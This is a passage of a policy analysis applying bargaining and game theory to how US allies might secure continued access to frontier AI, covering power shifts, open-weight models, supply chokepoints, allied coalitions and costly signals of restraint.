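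Researchers can test the theory on a case that is still unfolding if they commit to a prediction early, as they still can with AI. The prediction would have to specify which state is declining relative to which, how far the balance should move and by when, and what the declining state could secure now but not later. If several allies had strong control over something the leader needs, expected to lose it within a few years, and still accepted vague promises about later access, that would count against the theory.

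### From strangers and rivals to allies

Almost all of this evidence concerns strangers or enemies. Quek described the game to players as a crisis between two countries, partly to discourage generosity. Abbink and colleagues used neutral labels, and their players fought about as often as Quek's. Neither told players they were dealing with a friend.

The versions most like an alliance let players talk or keep the same partner. Talking halved the share of declining players who fought immediately, though 29% still did, and many pairs agreed to split the 20 tokens evenly. Nobody could enforce these agreements, so talk between partners can evidently partly substitute for a contract.

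Keeping the same partner also helped, but this result probably overstates the benefit for real alliances. The balance of power reset at the start of each of the 20 rounds, so a rising player who took everything in the second stage soon faced a strong and resentful partner again. If the United States gains a lasting lead, its allies won't get their old bargaining position back the following year. Tingley's game is closer to that situation because the shift happened once and was permanent. In that game, a longer future together led to more rejected offers.

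The results on cost may carry over better, because an ally's ways of acting alone, such as buying from someone else, withholding a permit or paying for its own system, cost much less than war. In the Nanjing games, players often fought when fighting cost little, but in the later rounds they almost never fought when it was expensive. This suggests allies will take these smaller steps more readily than the peaceful record of alliances implies. But players could only accept or choose a winner-takes-all fight, so the games can't show how people behave when they can cooperate on most things and hold back on a few.

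The statistical studies are even less informative about allies, because they count wars and threats of force. They would record two allies that failed to agree on AI as a peaceful pair, even if the weaker one had spent billions on a duplicate system or withheld equipment the leader wanted.

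## What changes when the weaker side is an ally?

An ally that dislikes where its relationship with the leader is heading can withhold something the leader needs, build its own capacity, or leave and buy from someone else. These options are milder than war, and nobody expects the Netherlands or Japan to fight the United States over access to AI models. The condition for bargaining failure can still apply, because Powell allows the power that a side uses to be "military, economic, or more generally political".

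The strongest statistical evidence that Powell cites for the mechanism comes from American state politics rather than war. Rui de Figueiredo and Richard Vanden Bergh found that Democrats were more likely to tie state agencies to fixed procedures when their own hold on power looked temporary. Powell doubts that this finding applies where institutions are weak. Power shifts in large jumps in a legislature because a few seats can decide who controls everything, but relations between allies have no rule that turns a small change into a large one.

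### What an ally can lock in

Withholding supplies fits Powell's model least well of the ally's options, because a war in the model settles the division permanently. If an ally refused to sell chip-making machines for a year, it would still have to deal with the leader afterward, and the leader would have had a year to look for other suppliers.

Suppose the relationship is worth 1 a year to the two sides together. With a discount factor of 0.9, its total value from any year onward is 10. By next year, the leader will be able to secure 9.5 of that 10 without the ally's agreement, leaving the ally at most 0.5. If the ally withholds its supplies this year and earns 0.3 by selling them elsewhere, it gets at most 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.75. If it keeps supplying the leader, it has the same prospects for later years plus whatever share of this year's 1 it can negotiate.

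Any share above 0.3 is therefore better for the ally than carrying out its threat. The threat is still useful because it can raise the share the leader offers. But it improves the ally's position in later years only if the ally uses it to obtain something lasting, or if the interruption slows the leader's rise.

Building an independent capability is much closer to what Powell describes. A data centre, a trained workforce and a working model would remain if the leader broke its promises. But they waste part of the total, because the ally pays to duplicate what the leader does better. How much the ally locks in depends on what the system needs from abroad. Chips that have already arrived will run for years, but a system that needs new American chips or a renewed cloud contract can still be cut off.

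In the model, a side can lock in its payoff immediately, but building a useful system takes time. An ally that needs three years to build one must start well before the power shift, and the leader can respond in the meantime.

Leaving now secures something for an ally only if the opportunity is about to disappear. As in the earlier example of the ally with a steady 20 a year, a country that can leave on the same terms in five years has no reason to leave today. It would have a reason if another supplier offered a long contract only now, or if its own AI firms would not survive another few years without customers.

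### Which allies the leader can buy off

The most the leader can credibly offer in this example is all of this year's value plus the 0.5 that it can't take later:

1 + 0.9 × (10 − 9.5) = 1.45

An ally will accept this division if it could lock in 1.2 by building its own systems, but will refuse if it could lock in 2.0, even if some other division would leave both sides better off.

The result changes with the size of the shift and with who sets the terms afterwards.

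| Case | What the ally can lock in now | The most it can expect if it stays | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker ally | 1.2 | 1.45 | Stays |
| Stronger ally | 2.0 | 1.45 | Breaks away |
| Stronger ally, but the leader can later secure only 8.8 | 2.0 | 2.08 | Stays |
| Stronger ally that can still secure 2.0 next year | 2.0 | At least 2.8 | Stays |
| Weaker ally, and the leader later leaves it only 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.18 | Breaks away |

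In the model, the weakest allies settle because they have poor alternatives, even though they have the least protection against a stronger leader. The allies with the best alternatives have the most reason to break away.

This is true only of strength that is about to fade. In the fourth case, the ally can secure 2.0 both this year and next, so the leader can't later secure more than 8. The ally can therefore wait and bargain again. A country with a monopoly that will last for decades is in this position. The theory predicts trouble with a country whose supply is vital today but which the leader expects to replace soon.

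The 1.45 in the last row assumes that the leader takes no more than the 9.5 it could secure alone. If the ally's own alternative will be worth only 0.2 by then, a leader that dictates terms can also keep the remaining 0.3, in which case even the weaker ally does slightly better by leaving.

The model leaves out several features of real alliances. For example, it only lets the ally stay or leave, but a country can put some money into its own systems and still buy American ones. This makes a complete break less likely than the table suggests, and a partial one more likely.

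Japan or South Korea may also put its military protection at risk by leaving. That reduces what either could secure by breaking away, so smaller concessions would be enough to keep them in the alliance. The leader can exploit the same dependence to coerce them. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) models American pressure on Denmark over Greenland as a game and finds that coercion can succeed if nobody outside the dispute enforces the rules. When other NATO members are added, cooperation holds only if enough of them are willing to enforce the rules. Eight AI models also played the game 3,604 times for the paper, and threatening language made all of them escalate more, but this is weak evidence about governments.

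The number of players matters too. Powell concedes that a third party's change of sides could greatly alter the balance between the other two, and supports this with a study by Fearon and David Laitin of 30 civil wars, chosen at random from 139. It found that changes in foreign support for one side often coincided with the end of the war, and that most of these changes didn't result from events in the war itself.

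With several allies, what each can lock in depends on what the others do. Suppose three countries could each secure 1.2 alone or 2.0 through a joint AI project. The leader can win over any one of them separately by offering 1.45, but that offer won't win over all three once they have a workable plan to build together. The leader therefore has a reason to discourage such projects early and to negotiate with its allies one at a time.

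### Concessions that strengthen the leader

So far we have assumed that the leader grows stronger whatever the ally does. In reality, an ally's machines, memory chips, data-centre sites and industrial data help the leader pull ahead. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) studies this kind of problem using territory, which is valuable in itself and also helps its owner win the next war.

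In Fearon's model, one state proposes a new division of the territory in each round, and the other accepts it or fights. Each side's odds of winning a war depend on how much territory it held in the previous round. Each concession therefore weakens the state that makes it and invites another demand. One might expect that state to fight at once, since its opponent can't promise to stop.

Fearon proves that the two sides won't go to war, provided that small transfers of territory change the odds of winning only slightly. In each round, the stronger side demands just enough to leave its opponent indifferent between fighting and giving way. The opponent therefore never gains by fighting, and the stronger side gains by avoiding a war.

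Suppose that a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, that the discount factor is 0.9, and that a war would cost the retreating state as much as one round's income from the whole territory. According to Fearon's formula, the retreating state gives up 1% of the territory in each round. If it starts with half, it has none left after 50 rounds. If territory had no effect on power, it would give up 10% at once and keep the other 40% for good. Because the retreating state knows that concessions will weaken it, it resists more in each round, but it loses much more in the end.

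The retreat can also stop partway. If power responds only half as strongly to territory, so that an extra ten percentage points of territory add five points to the chance of winning, the division settles at 70 to 30. But if power responds more than proportionately when the sides are nearly equal, the side that starts behind loses, roughly speaking, almost everything. In AI, the outcome depends on whether extra chips and data bring diminishing returns or whether, as Leicht argues, a lead builds on itself.

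A break becomes possible if a small concession causes a large jump in power. Fearon's examples are mountain passes, rivers and strategic ground such as the Golan Heights. A state willing to give up ordinary land may fight to keep a ridge that protects its capital, because it expects much larger demands once it has lost the ridge.

In Fearon's version, a jump of any size can cause a war if the states are patient enough and one of them is dissatisfied with the current division. Powell shows that this depends on treating the damage from war as a fixed amount, which is trivial compared with the value of an endless future. If war instead destroys a fraction d of all value, it is certain only when the jump in the chance of winning is at least d/(1 − d). If war destroys a fifth of the value, the threshold is 25 percentage points, the same as for very patient states in the earlier worked example.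 The threshold may be lower for allies, since breaking away peacefully destroys less than war does.

Concessions that come only in large pieces have a similar effect. Fearon finds that in that case, patient states keep the peace when they are roughly equal or extremely unequal, and fight when the imbalance is moderate. As in the buy-off example, the very weak give in.

For AI, the important question about each concession is whether an ally can make it in small steps:

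- **Chip-making machines and memory.** Firms sell these piece by piece. Each shipment strengthens the leader a little and earns the ally money, so no single sale is worth a quarrel. The model predicts a slow decline in the ally's terms without any crisis. Helping the leader to make the same products at home would be a much larger step, because it could end the ally's hold on the supply altogether.
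- **Sites for data centres.** A new site adds to the leader's computing power, but the ally still controls the land and the electricity. Its bargaining position therefore suffers less than if it had exported the same capacity.
- **Industrial data.** An ally can share records one factory at a time, but it can't take back what the leader's firms have copied. Withholding data next year does nothing about last year's data.
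- **Promises not to join other projects.** A government either signs or doesn't. The draft State Department letter on "duplicative initiatives" is an example, if it does cover projects among allies. Signing costs nothing on the day, but it could remove the option of building jointly and so weaken an ally more than years of exports.

Private firms make most of the sales, so the small concessions may happen without a government ever deciding to make them. The government would notice its weaker position only later, when it negotiated about something else.

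An ally may also react by declining to build something. In the handbook chapter, Powell describes a party in power that could make a profitable investment but may have to leave the proceeds to its opponents. We can adapt this to an alliance by replacing the party's chance of staying in power with the ally's share of the gains.

Suppose that cooperation is worth 100, and that a data centre costing the ally 10 would raise its value next year to 130. An ally with a 40% share gains 12 and builds. With a 30% share, it gains only 9 and doesn't build. Economists call this the hold-up problem: one side pays for an investment and the other takes too much of the return. Now suppose the ally starts with 40%, but the data centre strengthens the leader so much that the ally's share falls to 35%. The ally would get 45.5 instead of 40, a gain of only 5.5, so it refuses to spend the 10, although the project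 would have created three times what it cost. Few people outside the ally's government might know about the refusal, and it wouldn't be seen as a diplomatic break.

### How rivals differ

Researchers do discuss preventive attack between rivals. According to *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states answer any bid for AI dominance with sabotage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Hendrycks and co-authors at the high end of the range of views on how likely preventive conflict is, and Zachary Burdette and co-authors at the low end. In a separate working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) also judge war unlikely, and think a state would more probably fight to keep a monopoly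 on human-level AI than to stop someone else from getting one.

Rivals and allies want different promises. Patell and Guest are concerned with reassuring a rival that the United States won't use AI to threaten the rival's survival, which is a promise to refrain from something. An ally mostly wants the leader to keep supplying models on decent terms. The leader has to keep this promise every year and can break it gradually, through delays, higher prices or weaker versions.

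Rivals with nuclear weapons may also depend less on American promises than allies do. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that even very advanced AI won't allow a state to disarm a well-prepared nuclear opponent or reliably block its missiles. If so, such a rival keeps a good deal of its security after a power shift. Britain has its own nuclear weapons, but Japan, South Korea, Canada and the Netherlands don't, and they rely on the American guarantee. Karl Mueller, another contributor, cautions that political leaders act on what they believe about AI, so a rival might attack out of mistaken fear. Allies also act on their beliefs, but a mistake would more likely lead them to waste money on a system they didn't need.

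### The leader's government and its firms

The models treat the leader as a single player, but allies have to deal with both a government and its firms. Patell and Guest think this matters less than it seems, because the government can buy what it needs from the firms and the two may become more closely linked. Foreign governments may also treat them as one, whether or not they act as one. For example, Chinese military researchers regarded DeepMind, which developed the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power, although a private company owned it.

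This is a good answer for rivals, who mainly worry about what the American military might do. It is less convincing for allies, who buy a commercial service that the government can block even when the seller is willing, as it did in June 2026.

The division also makes an ally harder to buy off. In the example, the leader offered all of this year's value and a smaller share of later years. The firms would have to provide much of this year's value, as cheap access or reserved computing power, while only the government can make promises about export rules. If the government can't make the firms contribute and can deliver only half of this year's value itself, the best credible offer falls from 1.45 to 0.95. Even the ally that could lock in only 1.2 would then do better to leave.

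Powell shows that a government may also reject a settlement that is good for its country if conflict would improve its chance of staying in office. Suppose the party in power enjoys 70% of a country's gains and the party out of power 30%. If a deal with an ally gives the government an even chance of keeping office, it can expect half of the gains. If cutting off foreigners raises that chance to 70%, it can expect 58% of whatever gains remain, so it would be willing to give up to about 14% of the country's gains to do so. A government in an allied country could make the same calculation about a popular break with Washington.

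Firms lose money when the government excludes foreign customers, so they may be useful to allies. The June order gave Anthropic an unusually strong reason to seek a quick solution, because the company had to switch off the models for Americans too. An order that a company could apply to foreigners alone would cost it less. If computing power were scarce, the company might sell the freed capacity to American customers at much the same price and have little reason to object.

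## Where does an ally's bargaining power come from?

In the basic model, anything that improves the ally's alternative also improves its deal. Bargaining theorists have since found that this holds for only some alternatives. Several of the options that allied governments discuss most add little to their bargaining power.

### Waiting and leaving

Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, distinguishes a party's inside option, which is what it receives while talks continue, from its outside option, which is what it gets by ending them for good. In Muthoo's example, a woman values her house at £50,000 and a buyer would pay up to £70,000. If they are equally patient, they will probably settle on £60,000. Her inside option is the pleasure of living in the house during the talks. The greater that pleasure, the less hurried she is and the better the price she gets.

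Suppose a seller can get £60,000 from one buyer. A firm offer from someone else is her outside option. An offer of £59,000 doesn't help her, because the first buyer knows she would rather take the £60,000 than carry out a threat to leave. If the offer is £65,000, the first buyer has to match it, but needs to pay only a penny more.

Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton derived this result formally, and *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) sets it out. In the model, two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie of size 1. Neither gets anything until they agree, and each round of delay multiplies the value of the pie by a discount factor δ. Without outside options, the first proposer gets 1/(1 + δ) and the other player gets δ/(1 + δ). If δ is 0.9, they get about 0.53 and 0.47.

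Suppose the second player can also leave for a payoff of e. If e is below 0.47, the deal doesn't change, because the second player does better by making a counter-offer than by leaving. If e is above 0.47, the second player gets exactly e.

Take the earlier example, and suppose that the leader's 50 and the ally's 20 are what each makes in a year while a standoff lasts. With V for the total of 100, i for the ally's inside option and j for the leader's, an equal split of the surplus gives the ally

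x = (V + i − j)/2,

which is 35. The ally gets more only if it has an outside option worth more than x.

| Situation | Ally's share |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 35 |
| The ally makes 30 during a standoff instead of 20 | 40 |
| The leader makes 40 during a standoff instead of 50 | 40 |
| The ally could leave for good and make 30 | 35 |
| The ally could leave for good and make 38 | 38 |
| The leader now makes 64 during a standoff, and the ally has no exit | 28 |
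| The same, but the ally could leave for good and make 30 | 30 |

An exit worth 30 does not help the ally today. Once the leader has grown stronger, the same exit, if still open, limits how far the ally's share can fall.

A weak exit option can help an ally more than the principle suggests, for two reasons. First, Muthoo points out that if talks may collapse for reasons neither side controls, what each would get after a collapse affects the deal, even if neither would choose to leave. After June 2026, an ally can't rule out a sudden order from Washington, so even a mediocre fallback can help it in the talks. Second, the formal model lets a player leave only after refusing an offer, which gives the opponent a last chance to make a better one. If a player can instead leave as soon as the opponent rejects its proposal, it can present that proposal as final. Binmore and colleagues note that the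 opponent then believes the threat to leave in some equilibria but not in others.

Laboratory evidence for the outside option principle is mixed. In *An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989), the principle predicted outcomes better than the usual method of adding half the surplus to each side's outside option. In *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, Kahn and Murnighan (1993) also varied the players' patience, the risk of breakdown and who moved first, and the theory's predictions largely failed. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and those with one seemed to expect this. Still, when the conditions of the game changed, behaviour tended to change in the direction the theory predicted. The principle is probably fairly good for judging which threats are stronger but poor for predicting exact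 terms.

### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are mainly an inside option. An ally can run them during a standoff, and nobody can take back the copies it has downloaded. How much they help depends on the frontier premium, which is how much more the best AI systems are worth than open or cheap alternatives.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures how far open models trail closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a broad index. On 3 December, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that developers of closed models may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, so open models could be further behind the leader's in-house models.

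Other measures give longer gaps. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight models* that the best open model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* *How far behind are open models?*, which compares results on 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests whose questions are secret. This suggests that public scores make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. But CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, rated one open model, GLM-5.2, as closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than overall, so it isn't settled which fields have the widest gaps.

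At METR's latest estimate of the pace of progress, a model three months behind the best model can handle tasks a little over half as long, and one six to seven months behind can handle tasks between a quarter and a third as long. This conversion is rough because the lags come from different tests.

For a lot of work, the difference between open and closed models hardly matters. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that either kind can do tasks that take less than about eight hours, and puts the best open model at 60% of the closed leader's price. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects open models to win a growing share of repetitive automation. The advantage of a leading closed model may therefore be small for an insurer that processes claims. It may be large for a bank that has to defend its network, because criminals can download any open model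 the bank could use. Epoch AI reports that the open model GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

An ally also needs regular new releases, because a downloaded model doesn't improve while closed ones do. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind closed models when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. Most of the ally's next updates would have to come from Chinese companies, which can stop releasing weights at any time.

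Washington has already debated a ban and decided against it, according to Mozilla. A ban would not remove copies already abroad. Restricting distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, could do more damage. Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that developers six to nine months behind the frontier owe part of their success to distillation, and expects American companies or their government to respond with stricter identity checks and narrower default access. If Leicht is right, open alternatives would fall further behind just as closed models became harder for ordinary allied customers to get.

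### Turning to China

In an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, Tom Davidson argues that middle powers' only credible alternative to American AI is Chinese AI. The United States needs its allies' chips, equipment and diplomatic support to stay ahead of China. If Washington refuses them frontier access and Beijing offers it, Davidson sees no reason for them to keep supporting the United States. He therefore argues that they should build a relationship with China now and be willing to send it the chips and equipment that currently go to the United States. He concedes that this is far outside what politicians would consider today.

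An ally's threat to change sides would frighten Washington, but that alone doesn't give the ally bargaining power. Muthoo imagines a corrupt policeman who catches a thief with a stolen million dollars. They split the money equally however severe the legal penalty is, because the policeman would get nothing by reporting the thief. The ally is in the policeman's position. Japan and South Korea would risk losing American protection by changing sides, and the Netherlands would risk its place in NATO. As long as American terms are better for an ally than changing sides, Washington can ignore the threat.

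The China option is more convincing as a lower limit on what an ally will accept. Suppose changing sides is worth 15 a year to an ally. That makes no difference while the ally gets 35, or even 25, but the leader can't push the ally below 15 without losing it. Davidson recommends pivoting to China only if the access America offers falls short of what allies need for their national security. In that situation, leaving might be the better choice.

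An ally doesn't have to change sides to use Kimi. China could also offer processors, hosted services and a promise to keep supplying new models, but Beijing would have as much trouble as Washington does making a binding promise to a customer that depends on it.

A threat to take a smaller step would be easier to believe. The Netherlands and Japan have restricted exports of chip-making equipment since 2023, largely at American urging and with China in mind. If either loosened its rules, its firms would gain sales. But the United States could respond using its foreign direct product rule, under which it claims control over certain goods made entirely abroad if American technology or software went into making them. In December 2024 it extended the rule to more chip-making equipment bound for China but exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls. It could withdraw the exemption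 if they dropped those controls.

The option of turning to China gives an ally the most bargaining power while the race is close. Davidson's argument assumes that nobody knows whether the United States or China will reach superintelligence first. If the United States pulled well ahead, it would need its allies' help less, and Chinese AI would be a worse substitute.

### An allied frontier project

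A group of middle powers could try to build a leading model. Leicht estimates this would cost about $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year. The annual cost is less than a fifth of what five American companies may spend on capital projects in 2026, so a large coalition could afford it. But it is many times the public money behind the European Union's gigafactory tender.

A project could be worth its cost even if the allies never use it, because it could force the leader to offer them more. Suppose a group of allies expects to get 25 a year from the leader in the long run. If they spend 10 a year for four years on a project, they could leave and get 30 a year from the fifth year on, so the leader would have to raise its offer to 30 to keep them. With a discount factor of 0.9, the extra 5 a year is worth about 33 today, slightly less than the project's cost of about 34. But if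 the allies expect the leader to push them down to 20 a year, the project gains them 10 a year, worth about 66 today, and is clearly worth building.

The allies' threat to build their own system is therefore more believable the worse they expect to be treated. The leader could make the project pointless by treating them a little better, if it could convince them that this would last. Otherwise it can attack the project directly. A system that runs on American processors, like Japan's Noetra, is easy to obstruct, and the leader has four years to do it.

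The bigger doubt is whether the system would be worth 30 when it was finished. The allies would have less experience than the leader, which would keep improving its own systems while they built theirs. Davidson doesn't recommend trying, because catching up looks very hard. Leicht is also confident that middle powers can't solve the access problem today by building frontier systems, but wants them to keep some ability to build in case everything else fails. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for less demanding "sovereign AI" strategies, which would let a country influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its own interests. A model good enough for hospitals and ministries would raise the ally's inside option for much less than $500 billion, but it would not replace the best American systems in cyber defence.

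### Chokepoints

Allies can also make a standoff more expensive for the leader. Davidson thinks allies gain bargaining power as customers, because a bigger market lets AI companies charge higher prices and heavy use makes it costly for those companies to cut allies off. Leicht replies that each additional user of a frontier model takes up scarce processors, so an interested buyer has much less influence than it would with ordinary software. Leicht's point seems stronger as long as processors are scarce.

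Processors depend on supplies from a few places, which gives allies more bargaining power. A supply is a chokepoint when the other side needs it and cannot soon replace it. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, argues that control over chokepoints can give states power that doesn't come directly from military strength.

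In the formula for the ally's share, only the difference between the two inside options matters, so using a chokepoint to stop a supply improves the ally's terms if the leader loses more than the ally does. If the leader loses 10 a year and the ally loses 5, the ally's share rises by 2.5. If both lose the same amount, the ally's share stays the same, and if the ally loses more, its share falls.

| Supply | When the leader would feel a halt | What weakens the threat | What the leader can do |
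|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines (Netherlands) | Slowly, because chip factories keep the machines they have, although these need parts and servicing | Many of the machines go to factories in Taiwan and South Korea, so other allies would suffer too | Withhold American components, including light-source parts that ASML makes in California |
| High-bandwidth memory (South Korea) | Within months, because every new AI processor needs it | South Korea relies on American troops, and the American firm Micron also makes this memory | Build up stocks and pay Micron to expand |
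| Chip fabrication (Taiwan) | Within months | Taiwan relies on American support against China | Move more production to the United States |

Taiwan could do the most damage but is the least likely to try. The Netherlands could make its threat more safely, but the threat would work slowly, and the Netherlands would have to be willing to hurt its own customers in Asia first.

Stockpiling weakens all these threats. As Muthoo notes, Margaret Thatcher's government had the Coal Board build up about a year's supply of coal before it took on the miners' union. A leader that expects a dispute can likewise stockpile memory chips and spare parts.

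American export rules can block a Dutch or Korean firm's sales to other customers, but they can't force it to supply the United States. The controls of December 2024 also cover high-bandwidth memory made abroad, so if the South Korean government stopped sales to American companies, it couldn't simply let its firms sell the same memory to China. In the earlier example, an ally that withheld its supplies from the leader for a year still earned 0.3 by selling them elsewhere. If the leader can block those sales, the ally earns nothing from the product during the standoff.

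No ally has yet used one of these supplies against the United States in a dispute over AI, so there is little evidence about how either side would behave. An ally's most believable threats are small, reversible steps, such as slowing approval of an export licence, because they do the ally little harm. But even a small step shows the leader where it is vulnerable. If the leader responds by paying for a second supplier, the ally will have used up several years of bargaining power to win one dispute.

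### Bargaining together

Suppose three allies sell the leader supplies that can partly replace one another, and each ally loses 5 if it stops selling. If one stops, the leader loses only 4, so the threat is useless. If two stop, the leader loses 12 and they lose 10, which improves their terms by 1 in total. If all three stop, the leader can no longer work around them and loses 40, while they lose 15. Together they can expect an extra 12.5, or about 4.2 each.

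The leader can do better by buying off one member. An ally offered 5 to leave the group gains, because it would get only 4.2 by staying. The other two can then extract only 1 between them, so the leader pays 6 in all instead of 12.5. The leader can pay even less if the allies fear that one of them will defect. An ally that expects another to sign first expects to be left with 0.5, so it should accept an offer of 1. The coalition can therefore collapse even though all three members would have been better off if it had held.

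Competition for scarce access helps the leader further. Suppose the leader has spare computing power for only one customer, and two allies value it at 100 and 60. If the first ally were the only customer, it could expect to pay 50. According to the outside option principle, the second ally's presence raises the price to 60, although the second ally gets nothing. But in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea show that very patient players could settle on any price from 50 to 100, or lose value by delaying agreement.

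Allies have so far mostly joined American arrangements. Japan and South Korea entered Pax Silica early, and the European Union followed in late June 2026, after France initially opposed it. Brookings takes this as a sign of European fragmentation and concludes that governments fall back on a Washington-run framework when they haven't built their own. The European Union joined in the same month as the cut-off, when its members had an unusually good reason to hold out for terms on access.

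Middle powers also want different things. According to a Carnegie Endowment analysis, shifting groups of them are likely to join or leave particular projects rather than form a consistent united front. A joint threat would cost some of them more than others. If the group threatened to hold back lithography machines, the Netherlands would lose the sales while Britain and Canada shared the benefit, so they would probably have to compensate the Dutch.

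Chatham House argued in June that earlier cyber crises had shown middle powers to be stronger together. In October, its *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) called on Britain to help advance such cooperation, which it says other middle powers increasingly see as necessary. Britain has some advantages as an organiser. Its AI Security Institute can test frontier models, which few other governments can do, and Britain doesn't compete with its partners to sell memory or lithography machines.

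But Britain has no comparable hardware to withhold. Google DeepMind and the chip designer Arm are based there, but seizing DeepMind's British company would not give the government Google's data centres. Britain also received early access to Mythos when most allies did not. Washington could therefore win Britain over by promising only continued access for one institute, and the other members would know this from the start.

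The European Union has gone furthest towards solving this problem among its members. Since December 2023, its Anti-Coercion Instrument has allowed it to retaliate jointly against economic pressure if a qualified majority of governments agrees, so an outside power can't block a response by winning over just one of them. However, it doesn't bind Britain, Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, and the last two supply the memory and the finished chips.

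A wider group could agree that the leader must offer every member whatever it offers one. In the example, winning over one ally with an offer of 5 would then require the leader to concede 15 in total, which is more than the 12.5 it would concede to the whole group. The rule works only if each member would turn down a better private offer, and a government that needs access to a new model within weeks might accept one.

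## Can an AI leader make its promises binding?

An ally that expects to lose bargaining power would like to trade what it has now for good treatment later. The trade works only if the leader can make a promise that it will still want to keep, or be unable to break, once it is stronger. Patell and Guest give the fullest list of ways the United States might make such a promise, though they had adversaries in mind rather than allies. To address the danger of preventive war, they propose restraint, meaning that the United States would convince rivals it would leave them alone even if its AI made them easy to crush.

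### Why a promise made today may not hold

Patell and Guest identify two difficulties. The first, which is related to Powell's condition, is that the power shift changes how much a given financial loss matters to the leader. Forfeiting $100 billion would hurt the American government today, but it might hardly notice the loss if AI had multiplied the size of its economy. The second is that good behaviour now is weak evidence of how the government will behave later, because other countries can still punish it now.

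The second difficulty is that the leader's intentions may change. Elections bring in new people, and those already in office may want more as they become able to get it. No official has ever held the kind of power that a decisive advantage would bring, so a rival may well assume the worst about how it would be used.

These difficulties are greatest when a rival is sure both that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and that it wants to use it. A real government would probably doubt at least one of these things, or expect to catch up later. A weaker assurance might then be enough, and it would only need to last until the situation changed.

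### Four kinds of costly signal

Anyone can promise restraint, so a rival learns little from a bare promise. A government can make its promise more believable by attaching a cost to it. In 1997, Fearon distinguished two ways of doing this: tying one's hands and sinking costs. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more by considering when the government incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on the government's later actions.

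| Signal | When the leader pays | Does it pay if it keeps its word? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | No | A public promise that would damage its reputation if broken |
| Sunk cost | Now | Yes | Money spent on research into making AI systems obey limits |
| Installment cost | Later | Yes | The yearly expense of a base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now | No, it gets the payment back | A deposit held by a third party |

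Real signals often combine different kinds of cost. The United States, for example, keeps nuclear weapons in Europe to show that it would defend its allies. Building the storage is a sunk cost, and running each base is an installment cost, which Quek puts at roughly $260 million a year.

Sunk costs can help a state show that it will fight, because a state that cares more about the prize will spend more to protect it. They don't help an AI leader show restraint, because an aggressive leader will spend at least as much to look harmless. The aggressive leader gains more from being believed than a restrained one does, since it can dominate others afterwards.

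### How large the penalty must be

Patell and Guest model this as a game between a future leader and a rival. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. The leader first chooses a signal of size m. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive conflict, which would end the game with each side losing c. If the rival holds back, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to dominate the rival. An aggressive leader gains V_D from doing so, a restrained one gains nothing, and the rival loses V_B, which is more than c. If the leader leaves the rival alone, both get zero.

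With tied hands, the leader pays m only if it dominates the rival. An aggressive leader would then get V_D − m by breaking its word and zero by keeping it, so it keeps its word only if

m ≥ V_D.

Suppose an aggressive leader would gain 100 from domination and its rival would lose 80, while each side would lose 20 in a preventive conflict. If the penalty for breaking a promise of restraint is 30, an aggressive leader makes the promise, waits for its advantage, then breaks the promise and comes out 70 ahead. Only a penalty of 100 or more removes the temptation. The rival still doesn't know whether the leader is aggressive, but it can hold back because either kind of leader would now keep the promise.

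A sunk cost of any size can't distinguish a restrained leader from an aggressive one. A restrained leader would spend up to 20 to avoid the conflict, but an aggressive one would spend up to 120, because it avoids the same conflict and gains 100 afterwards. Any expense large enough to deter the aggressive leader would also deter the restrained one.

| Signal | Most a restrained leader would accept | Most an aggressive leader would accept | Size that makes an aggressive leader keep its word |
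|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Any amount | Any amount | 100 |
| Sunk cost | 20 | 120 | None |
| Installment cost | 20 | 120 | None |
| Reducible cost | Any amount | Any amount | 100 |

Patell and Guest find one exception, a rather special case in which tied hands or reducible costs do reveal the leader's type. An aggressive leader may be so afraid of leaving its advantage unused, and letting the rival catch up, that it would rather fight early. In the example, that fear would have to be worth at least 20 and the penalty at least 120.

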